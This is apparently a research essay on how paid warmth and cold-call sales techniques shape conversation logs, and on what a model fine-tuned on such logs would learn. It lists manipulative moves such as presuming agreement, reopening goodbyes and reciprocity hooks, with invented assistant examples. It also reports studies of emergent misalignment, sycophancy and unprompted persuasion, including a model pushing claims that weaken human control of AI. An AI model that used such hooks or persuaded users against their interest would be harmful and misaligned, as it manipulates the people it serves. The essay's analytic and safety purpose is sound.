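Male agents described long and sometimes very personal conversations with distressed clients, but few found the job stressful. They said they were educating people, who could then make up their own minds. One, DeShawn, estimated that the firm's interest came before the client's at least 98% of the time, and said this didn't bother him. Women had more trouble because clients and employers expected them to act almost as therapists, which clashed with selling. They doubted they were helping, so they ended up feigning care and optimism. Many quit or moved to negotiating with creditors. Nearly all the women in the formal interviews had already left the agent's job, so the sample probably overstates how unhappy women agents were, although Tufail also spoke to seven who were still doing it.

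If this account is right, the agents who worried most about their clients were the ones who had to fake warmth. Some of the men were doing what Hochschild would call deep acting, because they had found a way of looking at the job that removed the conflict for them. They probably sounded more sincere, but the service was no safer for the client.

### What reaches the transcript

A developer who collected conversations from workplaces like these would have to read them to know what the workers said, because the company's manual would be a poor guide. If The Gym's advisers were telling the truth, their conversations would be gentler than their training course, while Mermaid's calls would be pushier than its rules on asking permission.

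Staff turnover also affects what an archive of workers' messages contains. Turnover among The Gym's advisers was above 100%, and the women who left debt settlement had misgivings about it. Somebody who stays for three years writes far more messages than somebody who quits after a fortnight, so a large archive will over-represent people who could tolerate the job. Those people may be kinder than average or just less troubled by selling.

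A transcript doesn't record whether a worker's warmth was sincere. Suppose two airline agents each type "I know just how you feel" to a passenger whose suitcase has gone missing. One lost her own suitcase last week and the other feels no sympathy. If the earlier messages are the same, the two replies are identical as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. Sincerity could affect the model only by changing the wording, for example if the first agent went on to ask whether there was any medicine in the case. Hochschild spoke to a flight attendant who had seen passengers wince at a colleague's sugary voice, a cue that is missing from text.

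### Isn't paid warmth often a good thing?

Many people who are paid to be kind really are kind, and their kindness is useful. Hochschild says emotional labour is "potentially good", since nobody wants a surly waitress, and she credits it with much of the everyday civility between strangers. Nursing is the clearest case. A nurse who coaxes a patient to eat is paid to do it and may be too tired to feel much sympathy, but the patient needs the food and can see that she wants them to eat. That isn't manipulation under the working definition, even when her cheerfulness is only surface acting.

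This is a good argument against the view that pay turns warmth into manipulation. It would be a mistake to discard a conversation because the friendly worker was paid, and a model trained only on unpaid kindness would miss a lot of skilled care. But the debt settlement agents show that workers can be sincere and still manipulate people. The working definition depends on neither pay nor sincerity, so each message still has to be judged by it.

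Some cases are still hard to judge. One flight attendant told Hochschild that if her plane were about to come down in water, she could probably keep the passengers from worrying too much, although she knew their chances were slim. This would hide something they might want to know and serve the airline's interest in order, but it might also save lives.

Written records may under-represent the best examples of paid warmth. In a preface to the 2012 edition, Hochschild describes how Beth Israel Hospital in Boston reorganised its nursing after a merger. Listening to a patient's story or patting an arm became less important, and the medical charts did not record them. A chat company stores every affectionate message because the messages are its product. Anyone gathering examples from existing records would therefore find the chat moderator's work much more easily than the nurse's.

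Chat moderation also lacks a protection that ordinary service work gives customers. Hochschild observes that people routinely discount commercial friendliness because "it's her job to be friendly", and count only the friendliness that seems meant for them personally. Airline passengers can do this because the uniform shows that the attendant is at work, but a man who believes he is texting a lonely student in California has no reason to discount the friendliness he receives.

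## How does sales talk make it harder to refuse or leave?

Leidner argued that sales scripts are powerful because customers can't stop the salesperson without being rude. Conversation analysis, which studies recorded talk turn by turn, can show where in a conversation the customer would have to be rude. Conversation analysts transcribe everything they can hear, including breaths, false starts and pauses timed to a tenth of a second. They look at how each person responded to the other and don't guess what the speakers were thinking.

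Much of the relevant research is on cold calls, in which a salesperson phones someone who didn't ask to hear from them. In a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, *The interactional organisation of initial business-to-business sales calls with prospective clients*, Humă (2018) analysed 150 recorded cold calls from three British companies that sell and lease office equipment, such as printers and phone systems. The nine salespeople were phoning staff at schools and businesses, known in the trade as prospects, and eventually wanted a face-to-face meeting.

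### Why it takes longer to say no

Much of conversation comes in pairs of turns. People expect a question to be answered and a request to be granted or refused, so silence after either is noticeable. People usually accept a request promptly and in a few words, but when they refuse, they tend to pause, say "well", give an explanation, and perhaps never say "no". Conversation analysts call acceptance the "preferred" response to a request, a term that describes this pattern rather than what anybody wants.

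One receptionist in Humă's recordings refuses this way, without saying so, when a caller asks for the business manager's name. She is silent for 0.7 seconds, makes several false starts, and then explains that the manager couldn't tell the caller anything different, so "there's no point really".

When someone hesitates before refusing, the caller has time to speak again first. In another call, a saleswoman asks a Mr Gupta if her company can come and have a chat about his phone systems. He doesn't answer at once, so she adds that they could see how to help him, and then that it could be next month or the end of this month. He agrees. In *Putting persuasion (back) in its interactional context*, Humă, Stokoe and Sikveland (2020) point out that by this stage a simple "no" would have sounded like an objection to the dates. Refusing the meeting itself would have taken a longer answer.

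It also takes two people to end a conversation politely. Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, observed that speakers have to bring a conversation to a close together. Typically one signals that they have nothing more to say, perhaps with "okay" or a summary of the plan. The other can then raise something new or go along with the ending, and they exchange goodbyes. Humă and Stokoe (2020), in *The anatomy of first-time and subsequent business-to-business ‘cold’ calls*, give a smooth example. The salesman repeats that his colleague will arrive at eleven on 29 January, the prospect says "Lovely", the salesman thanks him, and they say "Bye now" almost together. Someone who wants to end the call without the other person's cooperation has to skip some of these steps, which is probably why hanging up feels rude even when the call was unwelcome.

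### Getting a meeting without asking for one

Humă, Stokoe and Sikveland (2018), in *Persuasive conduct*, describe two groups of techniques in 153 cold calls. In the first group, salespeople build up to the request without disclosing it. One tells a prospect that the salesperson's own company is local and has been a senior partner of the prospect's phone supplier for over 24 years, and only then asks to come down for a chat. Another gets a school administrator to confirm that she has arranged to see a rival supplier, and then suggests that a visit would be timely. The administrator has helped make the case for a meeting before the caller proposes it. But she replies "Possibly" and says she has plenty of time, and the caller never gets the appointment.

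Ordinary conversation has lead-ins too, but the listener can usually tell what they lead to. A friend who asks "Are you busy on Friday?" is obviously about to suggest something, and anyone who isn't interested can say they're busy. In her thesis, Humă argues that the salespeople's build-ups differ because they don't reveal what is coming.

The second group of techniques makes the meeting sound minor, so the prospect has less to object to. Salespeople offered to "pop down" or "have a chat" and rarely mentioned selling. They also rebutted arguments against a meeting before the prospect could make them, according to Loughborough University's *Tricks cold callers use to keep you hanging on* (2018), a news release about the study.

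In a few calls the salesperson skips the request altogether. Humă and colleagues' 2020 article includes a short example, a call to a hotel.

The salesman begins by saying he promised to catch the prospect around now, after a chat in late December, which presents an unsolicited call as a kept promise. He adds that his company deals with a number of hotels and big restaurants. So far the prospect has said at most a faint "mm". Without a break, the salesman says he "just really wanted to tee up a time" for one of his experts to visit. This is the closest he comes to a request, but he phrases it as a statement about what he wants, which doesn't need an answer. The prospect says "Okay", which could mean "yes" or only "I'm listening". The salesman has already drawn breath to continue, and he doesn't find out which it is before asking if the prospect has a date in mind. After half a second, the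 prospect starts going through his week out loud and offers next Tuesday.

The prospect has now proposed a date for a meeting he never clearly agreed to. People normally decide whether to meet before they decide when, so a question about dates implies that they have already agreed. Answering "no" would only have meant that he had no date in mind. To refuse the meeting, he would have had to reopen a question the salesman was treating as settled.

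Humă and colleagues conclude that persuasion often contains no single persuasive message. The hotel call supports this. Its effect comes from the order and timing of fairly bland remarks, so searching the transcript for pushy phrases would turn up very little.

Two other callers in the article reach the same point in different ways. One tells a prospect that his colleague Eva advised her to schedule a meeting with him, then asks about December or January. Another asks to "reschedule" a meeting from the previous year. The researchers say they can't tell whether that meeting was ever arranged and don't need to decide. That's reasonable in a study of how talk works, but the answer matters a lot to anyone looking for manipulation, because the caller was either reminding the prospect of a real meeting or lying about one he had invented.

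There is a good case that the hotel call was manipulative under the working definition, because the salesman removed the moment when the prospect would normally have decided, and did so for the company's benefit. But the transcript doesn't show whether the prospect wanted new phones and was glad of the visit. If he was, there was little reasoning to bypass.

### What a first call is for

Humă and Stokoe's 2020 article separates first calls from later ones. In the 41 first calls, the salespeople gathered information, such as when a printer contract would expire, and then took the prospect's contact details and arranged to be in touch again, in either order. In later calls, they secured agreement to a meeting, scheduled it and then took contact details, always in that order because each step depended on the one before. The hotel salesman could therefore imply that the prospect had agreed to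 meet just by starting to schedule the meeting.

A first call also gives the salesperson a shared past to mention next time. One school employee agreed to receive an email and an update in about a year, which gave the company a reason to ring her again. Salespeople already acted familiar in 32 of the 41 first calls, introducing themselves as if the other person ought to know them, with phrases like "It's Kathryn calling from Ladybird". In later calls they mostly skipped the introduction and asked the receptionist for the prospect by first name. One asked for "your lovely Evan Dambry". Neither the receptionist nor the researchers could check how well the caller knew Evan.

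Chat moderators like Asia have a much richer shared past to work with, because they inherit the whole history of a conversation.

### What callers do with a refusal

*Resistance in business-to-business “cold” sales calls* (Humă and Stokoe, 2023) divides prospects' resistance in 159 calls into "blocks" and "stalls". A block rejects the sale and moves towards ending the call, while a stall delays the sale, for example by asking for an email instead of a visit. Humă's thesis describes in detail what the callers did next.

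Some salespeople argued when they were refused. A head teacher told a saleswoman there was no point in an email because the school had a long contract. She replied that he would be looking at costs when it expired, "wouldn't you?", and he ended the call abruptly a few seconds later. A man at a window company told a woman selling advertising in a school leaflet that windows and education didn't go together. She began to list other kinds of business that advertised in her leaflets, and he thanked her for her time.

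Agreeing with the refusal could work better. A salesman offering online advertising called the window company, which told him it had its own marketing people. He said "Absolutely," then described his service again as something new that would send local customers to this firm and "nobody else". After two seconds of silence, the prospect said "Go on."

The most persistent caller in the thesis tried changing the subject, and turned a prospect's excuse for refusing a meeting into a reason to invite a second person. The prospect said there wouldn't be much point in meeting because he had no idea whether the offer would be any use to the company. The salesman didn't dispute this, and asked how much the company spent on phones. The prospect didn't know, but when the salesman asked whether a finance director would, he was sure of it. "Can we bring him in on the meeting as well?" asked the salesman,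 and the prospect said "Possibly".

The same prospect then stalled, asking for a call at the end of the following week, after he had spoken to his managing director. The salesman offered to send a provisional calendar invitation that they could move if necessary, and by the end of the call he had secured the meeting. With an invitation in place, the prospect would have to cancel if he didn't want to meet.

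In another call, a prospect asked for some information by email. The salesman said there was so much on offer that somebody should first visit for half an hour to find out what to send. The prospect said "Okay", and the salesman, who had his diary open, asked about a visit in late February.

Humă reports that calls with blocks often ended without a sale, two of them with the prospect hanging up, but that salespeople overcame most of the stalls. This fits Leidner's explanation fairly well, because someone who politely softens "no" into "not yet" gives the caller a reason to keep talking, while someone blunt gets off the phone. The people who stalled may also have been more interested from the start.

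Even blunt people may have to refuse several times. In one first call, a prospect realises he is talking to a salesperson and says so. She admits it but says she wants to know when his contract is up for review. He answers that his company is happy with its current supplier. She says she is sure it is and asks again. He repeats his answer. "You don't know when the contract's up for review?" she asks, as though he had forgotten the date rather than declined to give it. He says "Okay. Thank you" and hangs up before she can reply.

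### How well do the techniques work?

These studies describe the techniques much better than they measure their effect. Humă cites an outside estimate that about 3 in 100 cold calls produce an appointment, so most people manage to refuse. Humă and colleagues say prospects refused open requests more readily than meetings the caller took for granted, but the 2020 article gives no rates. The thesis reports only a few calls without a real request, all later calls in which the salesperson could mention earlier contact. Those prospects may have been easier to persuade anyway.

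*Preference Organisation and Turn Design as Interactional Resources for Persuasion in Telesales* (2025), a book chapter that also uses 159 sales calls, compares requests built around "when" with requests built around "if". An invented pair would be "When could we come and see you?" and "I wonder if we could come and see you." The "when" requests were more effective at getting replies that moved the sale forward, which the chapter attributes to their leaving less opportunity for rejection. That explanation is plausible and would also cover the hotel call, but salespeople may be more inclined to say "when" if they sense some interest. Recordings of ordinary calls can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the interest, but an experiment that randomly assigned the wording could.

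Humă's findings were also used in a training course for salespeople, who reported that their appointment rates had doubled. This is weak evidence that the techniques work, because the salespeople may misremember and Humă had worked with the team that ran the course. It does suggest that people can teach these techniques deliberately, as the agency tried to do with its own techniques in its manual for OnlyFans chatters.

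The publications provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the sets of 150, 153 and 159 calls seem to overlap heavily. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the same few salespeople selling the same few products over one winter. A salesperson who has booked an appointment is happy to end the call, whereas a company that charges by the message wants the conversation to continue indefinitely. The calls are therefore better evidence of how talk makes it hard to refuse than of how it makes it hard to leave.

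### A checklist for text conversations

Some of these techniques depend on sound and don't carry over to a text chat, where nobody can hold the floor by drawing breath or start a sentence while the other person is still saying "okay". Reluctance is also harder to notice in text. Humă, Joyce and Raymond (2023) reviewed research on how people resist in conversation, and the methods they list include tone of voice and bodily behaviour, which text doesn't convey. A slow reply might mean that the user is unwilling or that they are busy with something else.

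In text, though, the influencer can put the build-up, the presumed agreement and the question about dates into one message, which gives the reader no chance to interrupt. Leaving may be easier than on the phone, since a user can close the app without saying goodbye. But if the user does say goodbye, the other side can keep talking instead of saying goodbye back.

The table lists five moves to look for in a transcript, with invented examples from an assistant. The last column separates what the sales studies document from what extends beyond them.

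| Move | Invented example | In the sales studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the purpose | "You write most evenings, don't you? Then you'd get a lot out of the paid plan." | Yes |
| Presuming agreement | "Shall we talk at eight tomorrow, or is nine better?" | Yes |
| Treating a refusal as a question | "You'd rather not upgrade? Which part can I explain?" | Yes |
| Reopening a closing | "Sleep well! Oh, did your sister ever ring back?" | Partly. Callers kept going when prospects tried to end the call, but a new topic after a goodbye is an extension |
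| Disclosing something to invite disclosure | "I've never told anyone this, but I get lonely at night. What keeps you awake?" | No, this is an extension |

The fourth move most resembles the hooks described earlier, and experiments on how chatbots respond to farewells test it more directly than any sales call. The fifth is a reciprocity cue, a message that makes the listener feel they owe something in return, here a secret. It has little use in selling printers but would suit a chat moderator's job.

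The list leaves out minimising phrases such as "just a quick chat", although the studies document them well, because people use them so often out of politeness that a test for them would flag almost everybody.

A reader can't identify any of the five from a single message. An assistant that asks "Shall we talk at eight tomorrow, or is nine better?" isn't presuming agreement if the user has just asked for daily Spanish practice. Frequencies should also be measured against the opportunities for each behavior. An assistant can only reopen a conversation that the user has tried to end, so reopenings should be counted as a share of attempted goodbyes, not of all messages.

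### The same moves from people who are trying to help

People outside sales also talk this way. Humă notes that child protection officers, when callers resist their advice, use the same kind of question as the saleswoman who said "wouldn't you?" to the head teacher. Two of her co-authors, Sikveland and Stokoe, have studied how mediation services deal with reluctant callers and how police negotiators overcome resistance from people in crisis. An emergency call-taker who asks "What's the address?" without first asking whether the caller wants an ambulance is presuming agreement, and one who keeps a frightened caller on the line until the ambulance arrives is delaying the end of the call. Training an assistant never to do these things would be a serious mistake.

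The wording of a move therefore can't show that it is manipulative. Someone who dials the emergency number has already asked for help, so the call-taker's presumption that they want it is correct and serves them. Mediation is less clear-cut. A person who rings about a noisy neighbour and at first doesn't want to meet him may be better off if the service persuades them to, but the service also gains a client.

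Humă cites research on medical consultations in which patients' resistance to a recommended treatment helps them and the doctor reach a shared understanding of the illness. A doctor who hears that the tablets make a patient sick, for example, can change the prescription. Resistance did nothing comparable for the prospects in the cold calls. The salesman who suggested inviting the finance director took in everything his prospect told him and used it to bring the conversation back to the meeting.

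Even this clue can mislead, because a police negotiator talking to someone on a bridge also takes in every objection and keeps returning to the same goal, but does so for that person's benefit. A reader has to know who the speakers are and what each stands to gain to recognize this, and the transcript may not include that information.

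## What does a model copy when it imitates these conversations?

A model trained on these conversations gets the same transcript as a human reader, usually without any record of who stood to gain. What it learns depends on the training objective, which transcripts the developer chose, and which new situations the model treats as similar to those in the transcripts.

### Matching what workers said

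For a single demonstrated reply, the SFT loss adds up the negative log probabilities of its words. For a whole dataset, the developer adds up the losses of all the replies:

L(π) = −Σ log π(reply | conversation so far)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the worker's entire reply. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls this kind of training "behaviour cloning", a term roboticists also use for teaching a machine to copy a demonstrator.

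Suppose workers face the same farewell 100 times, and answer with a hook 20 times and a plain goodbye 80 times. If the model gives the hook a probability of q, these examples add −20 log q − 80 log(1 − q) to the loss. This amount is smallest when q is 0.2, and infinite if the model never uses the hook or always uses it. Training therefore pushes the model to give each reply as often as workers gave it in that situation.

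Pay can affect the model most directly by changing what workers say. If a retention bonus raised their use of hooks from 5% of farewells to 20% (invented figures), a model that imitated them perfectly would show the same increase. A manual that changed the workers' words in the same way would have the same effect on the model, because the training loss depends only on the words.

Real conversations almost never repeat exactly, though, so the model has to treat some different situations as alike. The formula doesn't settle which ones.

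### Long chats count for more

Pay can also affect how many examples each worker contributes. Every reply adds a term to the loss, as in the formula in *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on AI agents, which sums over all the steps of an episode. If two workers have the same number of chats, but one averages 10 replies per chat and the other 40, the second supplies 80% of the examples. If her chats are longer because she is good at keeping people talking, the model will mostly imitate her, in small talk as well as at farewells.

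A developer can prevent this by dividing each chat's loss by the number of replies in it, which would bring the two workers back to 50% each. Correcting for length is not unusual. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) reprints another paper's training objective, which divides by the length of the model's output.

### Keeping only the chats that worked

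Developers may also prefer to imitate only the best demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes scoring the demonstrations, discarding the poor ones and cloning the rest. For chat logs, the obvious score is whether the customer kept writing.

To use invented figures again, suppose workers use a hook at 20% of farewells, and chats continue after 40% of hooks and 5% of plain goodbyes. A developer starts with 1,000 farewells and keeps only those after which the chat continued:

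| Reply to the farewell | Before filtering | Chat continued, so kept | Share of kept examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 200 | 80 | 67% |
| Plain goodbye | 800 | 40 | 33% |

Hooks have gone from 20% of the examples to 67%, although no worker wrote anything differently. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the general rule for training weighted by reward: the model learns a distribution proportional to the original frequency times the reward. If the reward is the chance of success, hooks get a weight of 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 and plain goodbyes get 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, a ratio of two to one.

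The developer could then release the model, collect its chats and filter them the same way. If the success rates didn't change, hooks would make up 94% of the examples after this second round. But hooks would probably work less often, because people who get the same one every night will start to ignore it.

Filtering makes imitating workers more like rewarding engagement. Qin and Springenberg show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective in which successful examples earn a reward and others earn nothing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models with the ordinary SFT loss on messages that simulated audiences had preferred. Imitation and reinforcement learning still differ, because the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the workers' behaviour. Filtering can also only promote replies that somebody wrote, whereas a model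 that tries out its own replies for reward might find a way to keep users engaged that no worker had thought of.

The effect of filtering depends on what the developer counts as success. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company, some of whom had an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, and there was some evidence that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. The researchers think such tools may capture the habits of the most productive workers and spread them. This seems fine when productivity means solving customers' problems, but a chat company might define its best workers as those who keep customers from leaving, and filtering for their conversations could then teach a model the habits they use to do it.

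### What the transcript leaves out

A log may omit the reason a worker treated one customer differently from another. Suppose moderators can see how much credit each customer has left and, when customers say goodbye, use a hook only on those who have some. If half the customers have credit but the log doesn't record it, the model learns to use hooks at half of all farewells. It will then use them on people the moderators would have let go, unless something in the text indicates who has credit. Customers of a flirtation service have also paid for some flirtation, unlike a student asking an assistant for help with an essay.

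The loss doesn't include the worker's purpose either, but a model might infer some of it from enough conversations. Carroll and colleagues mention evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board, which the transcripts never show.

There is also a mathematical argument that models learn more than behaviour from imitation. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a method for inferring what reward would explain an expert's choices. They extracted this implicit reward from fine-tuned models, and training the models further on it improved the models' scores on instruction-following benchmarks.

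A reward recovered from chat logs would presumably favour hooks, but it might not capture why the worker used them, since "keep him paying" and "be good company" could explain many of the same messages. So it would be a stretch to say that SFT alone gives the model the worker's aim. But if a developer trained the model further on the recovered reward, the model would be rewarded for producing hooks.

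Conversation logs can also omit the rules that moderators had to follow. A moderator posing as a student in California has to answer "Are you real?" in character, and a company that sells invented identities has good reason to forbid any other answer. If the log includes the answer but not the rule, it gives the model an example of someone lying for no apparent reason.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why the missing rule could matter. They compare training a model to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked can become hostile in unrelated conversations, but this mostly doesn't happen when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. Adding the company's rule to each training example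 might similarly teach the model to play a role rather than to lie.

This remedy is imperfect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful or hostile when the questions were worded like the training requests. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the result varies a lot between models.

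### A local habit or a general character?

A model trained on chat moderators' messages might learn to use hooks only in conversations like the ones it was trained on. It would then use them when someone says goodbye in a flirtatious late-night chat, but not when someone finishes debugging a spreadsheet.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model suggests a more worrying possibility. On their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each demonstration is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. Someone who answers "I have to go now" by withholding news about a job interview could well be a clingy friend or a salesperson on commission. The model might therefore pick up other habits of such a person, like talking users out of cancelling a subscription or sulking when they mention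 seeing friends.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a habit stays confined to the system prompt it was trained under. A system prompt is the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. They fine-tuned 120 models, each on one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or praising the user, and under one of 15 system prompts. They defined a habit's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

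Before the fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Habits learned under prompts that moved it farther stayed narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread.

This suggests that how a developer presents the chat logs in training matters a great deal. If a model is trained on the messages of "Julie" under an instruction to play Julie, it may use the hooks mostly when playing her. Training on the same messages as the assistant's own replies would be more likely to change how the assistant behaves everywhere. But Zhao and colleagues varied only fixed system prompts. Much of the context in a chat log builds up over many messages, and they leave open whether that kind of context works the same way.

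A habit can be concentrated in one context and still spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent goblin metaphors to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which training had accidentally rewarded creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged roughly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. Yet during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI suspects that reusing the models' own outputs as supervised fine-tuning data helped to spread the habit. Because the original cause was a reward, this is better evidence about how habits spread than about what models learn from people.

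Both predictions assume that the model can still tell its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful examples can also damage this ability, so that the role a model plays has less influence on its behaviour. In that case, hooks might appear even in characters they don't suit, such as a strict headmaster who keeps prolonging a conversation with a pupil.

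### What would separate the two predictions?

Researchers could fine-tune a model on chat moderators' messages, then say goodbye to it in settings increasingly unlike the training data, from a companion app to a coding session. If the model has learned a local habit, hooks should become rarer as the setting changes. If it has inferred a general character, hooks should persist, and the model should also do things that no worker demonstrated, such as discouraging a user from asking a friend for advice. The undemonstrated behaviour is the better test, because a very broad habit could also produce hooks at every kind of farewell.

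Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a way to measure the spread. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, then tested them on others. For each pair of topics, they fitted a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope, β, measures how much the behaviour increases on the new topic for a given increase on the training topic. Models of different sizes and from different developers mostly fell near the same line.

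For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so models trained to flatter users who asked about law flattered users who asked about finance or sport about as often. This result is worrying because sycophancy is much more like a hook than unsafe medical advice is. But questions about law and finance are quite similar, and the jump from flirting to debugging is larger. The researchers also measured only the behaviour they had trained, so their result doesn't show that the models had acquired a sycophantic character that affects other behaviour.

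### Would the rest of training remove the habit?

Paid chat would probably be a small part of any general assistant's data, and the other examples might dilute its effect, depending on how many of them contain a farewell. Suppose, again with invented figures, that chat workers write 1% of a million replies and that 1 in 20 of their replies answers a goodbye. If only 1 in 1,000 of the remaining replies answers one, the chat workers supply about a third of the farewell examples. A model that can tell a lonely late-night chat from a coding session could also keep the habit in lonely chats, where there may be few other examples to dilute it.

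Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern with more harmful training data. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. In another experiment, they trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Harmful answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the system prompt specified a coding format. If the same is true of hooks, an assistant could say goodbye politely in most conversations and still try to keep people in the ones that resemble paid chat.

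A developer can also tell the assistant to let people end the conversation. Such instructions help, but they may not fully override training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model until it accepted every harmful request in their test. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model had accepted none. That was an extreme case, and a weaker habit might be easier to suppress. The developer also has to know about the habit before writing an instruction against it.

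Later training has worked better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Harmful answers fell to almost nothing on standard questions and to 0.41% under the coding prompt, which is about ten times the standard rate but still very low. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about quick repairs. In its experiments, the apparent cure of a misbehaving model by a handful of good examples was largely an effect of response length. With length controlled, the models could go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and repair.

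General helpful chat might not work as well against hooks. Hostile answers plainly conflict with it, but hooks are friendly, and examples about recipes and spreadsheets don't show the model how to say goodbye. A few thousand demonstrations of an assistant letting users end the conversation would probably help more.

Developers can also try to stop the habit from spreading. During training, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour. In one model, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. A company could use this to build a clingy fictional character without making its ordinary assistant clingy. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last few layers of the model, which reduced the spread of unsafe advice but made no difference to sycophancy.

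Examples of hooks are harder to remove than examples of goblins were, because OpenAI could filter its training data for creature words, but no particular words identify hooks.

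## Do models trained on persuasive examples become manipulative?

Several research teams have fine-tuned models on persuasive or agreeable text and measured what changed. None of them used paid chat, but they tested whether a model picks up the habit of persuading and carries it over to subjects the examples didn't cover. Much of this work responds to a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning on computer code had side effects far stranger than the habit it taught.

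### When narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues began the insecure-code experiments by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model sometimes said it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

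How often it happens depends heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

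They tested 12 open models, training each one twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three others became misaligned in only one run.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. They saved copies of each model during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill and avoided any measurable misalignment. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned. Both results could be right, because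 a model may be able to do a task reliably long before its loss stops falling.

Early stopping might prevent strange side effects in a model trained on chat logs, but it would be less useful against hooks. The hooks are part of the task, so the model would learn them first.

There is also evidence that misalignment spreads more to questions that resemble the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how close each test question is to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper also reports that no single "misalignment direction" carries over from one fine-tuned model to another, and that the effect differs from a change of persona. These findings favour the local-habit prediction over the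 general-character one. But the effect may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduces it and finds that both the misalignment and its apparent cure are highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

A single misalignment rate can also hide which bad behaviours a model shows. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. Manipulation was not one of the eight, so a model that had learned to pressure users could still score fairly well on this test.

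Domingues and colleagues also exclude from emergent misalignment any behavior the training data taught directly. A model trained to give bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice. By this standard, a model that learns hooks from chat moderators and uses them on new customers isn't emergently misaligned either, because it is doing what the examples showed. The claim that paid chat teaches manipulation therefore doesn't depend on emergent misalignment, though the stronger claim that the model would also start lying or sulking does.

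### Training on honest arguments

The most relevant experiment on persuasion is *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether training a model on arguments that were all truthful and about harmless subjects would make it start persuading people without being told to.

Chang and colleagues began with 1,294 arguments that researchers at Anthropic had collected in 2024 to measure persuasiveness. The arguments cover 56 claims, none of them on polarised or malicious topics. Chang and colleagues removed the 280 arguments that were deliberately deceptive, which left about a thousand. They presented each claim as a user's message and the argument as the assistant's reply, then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the full set three times.

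For the test, Chang and colleagues adapted a benchmark with 600 claims in six categories, removing its instruction to persuade the user. A simulated user says they doubt a claim, and another language model judges whether the tested model tries to convince the user that the claim is true.

| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
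| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The 36-point change on conspiracy theories is too big to come from the choice of test claims. If the 600 claims are spread evenly across the categories, each category has 100, and chance would almost never produce a change that large.

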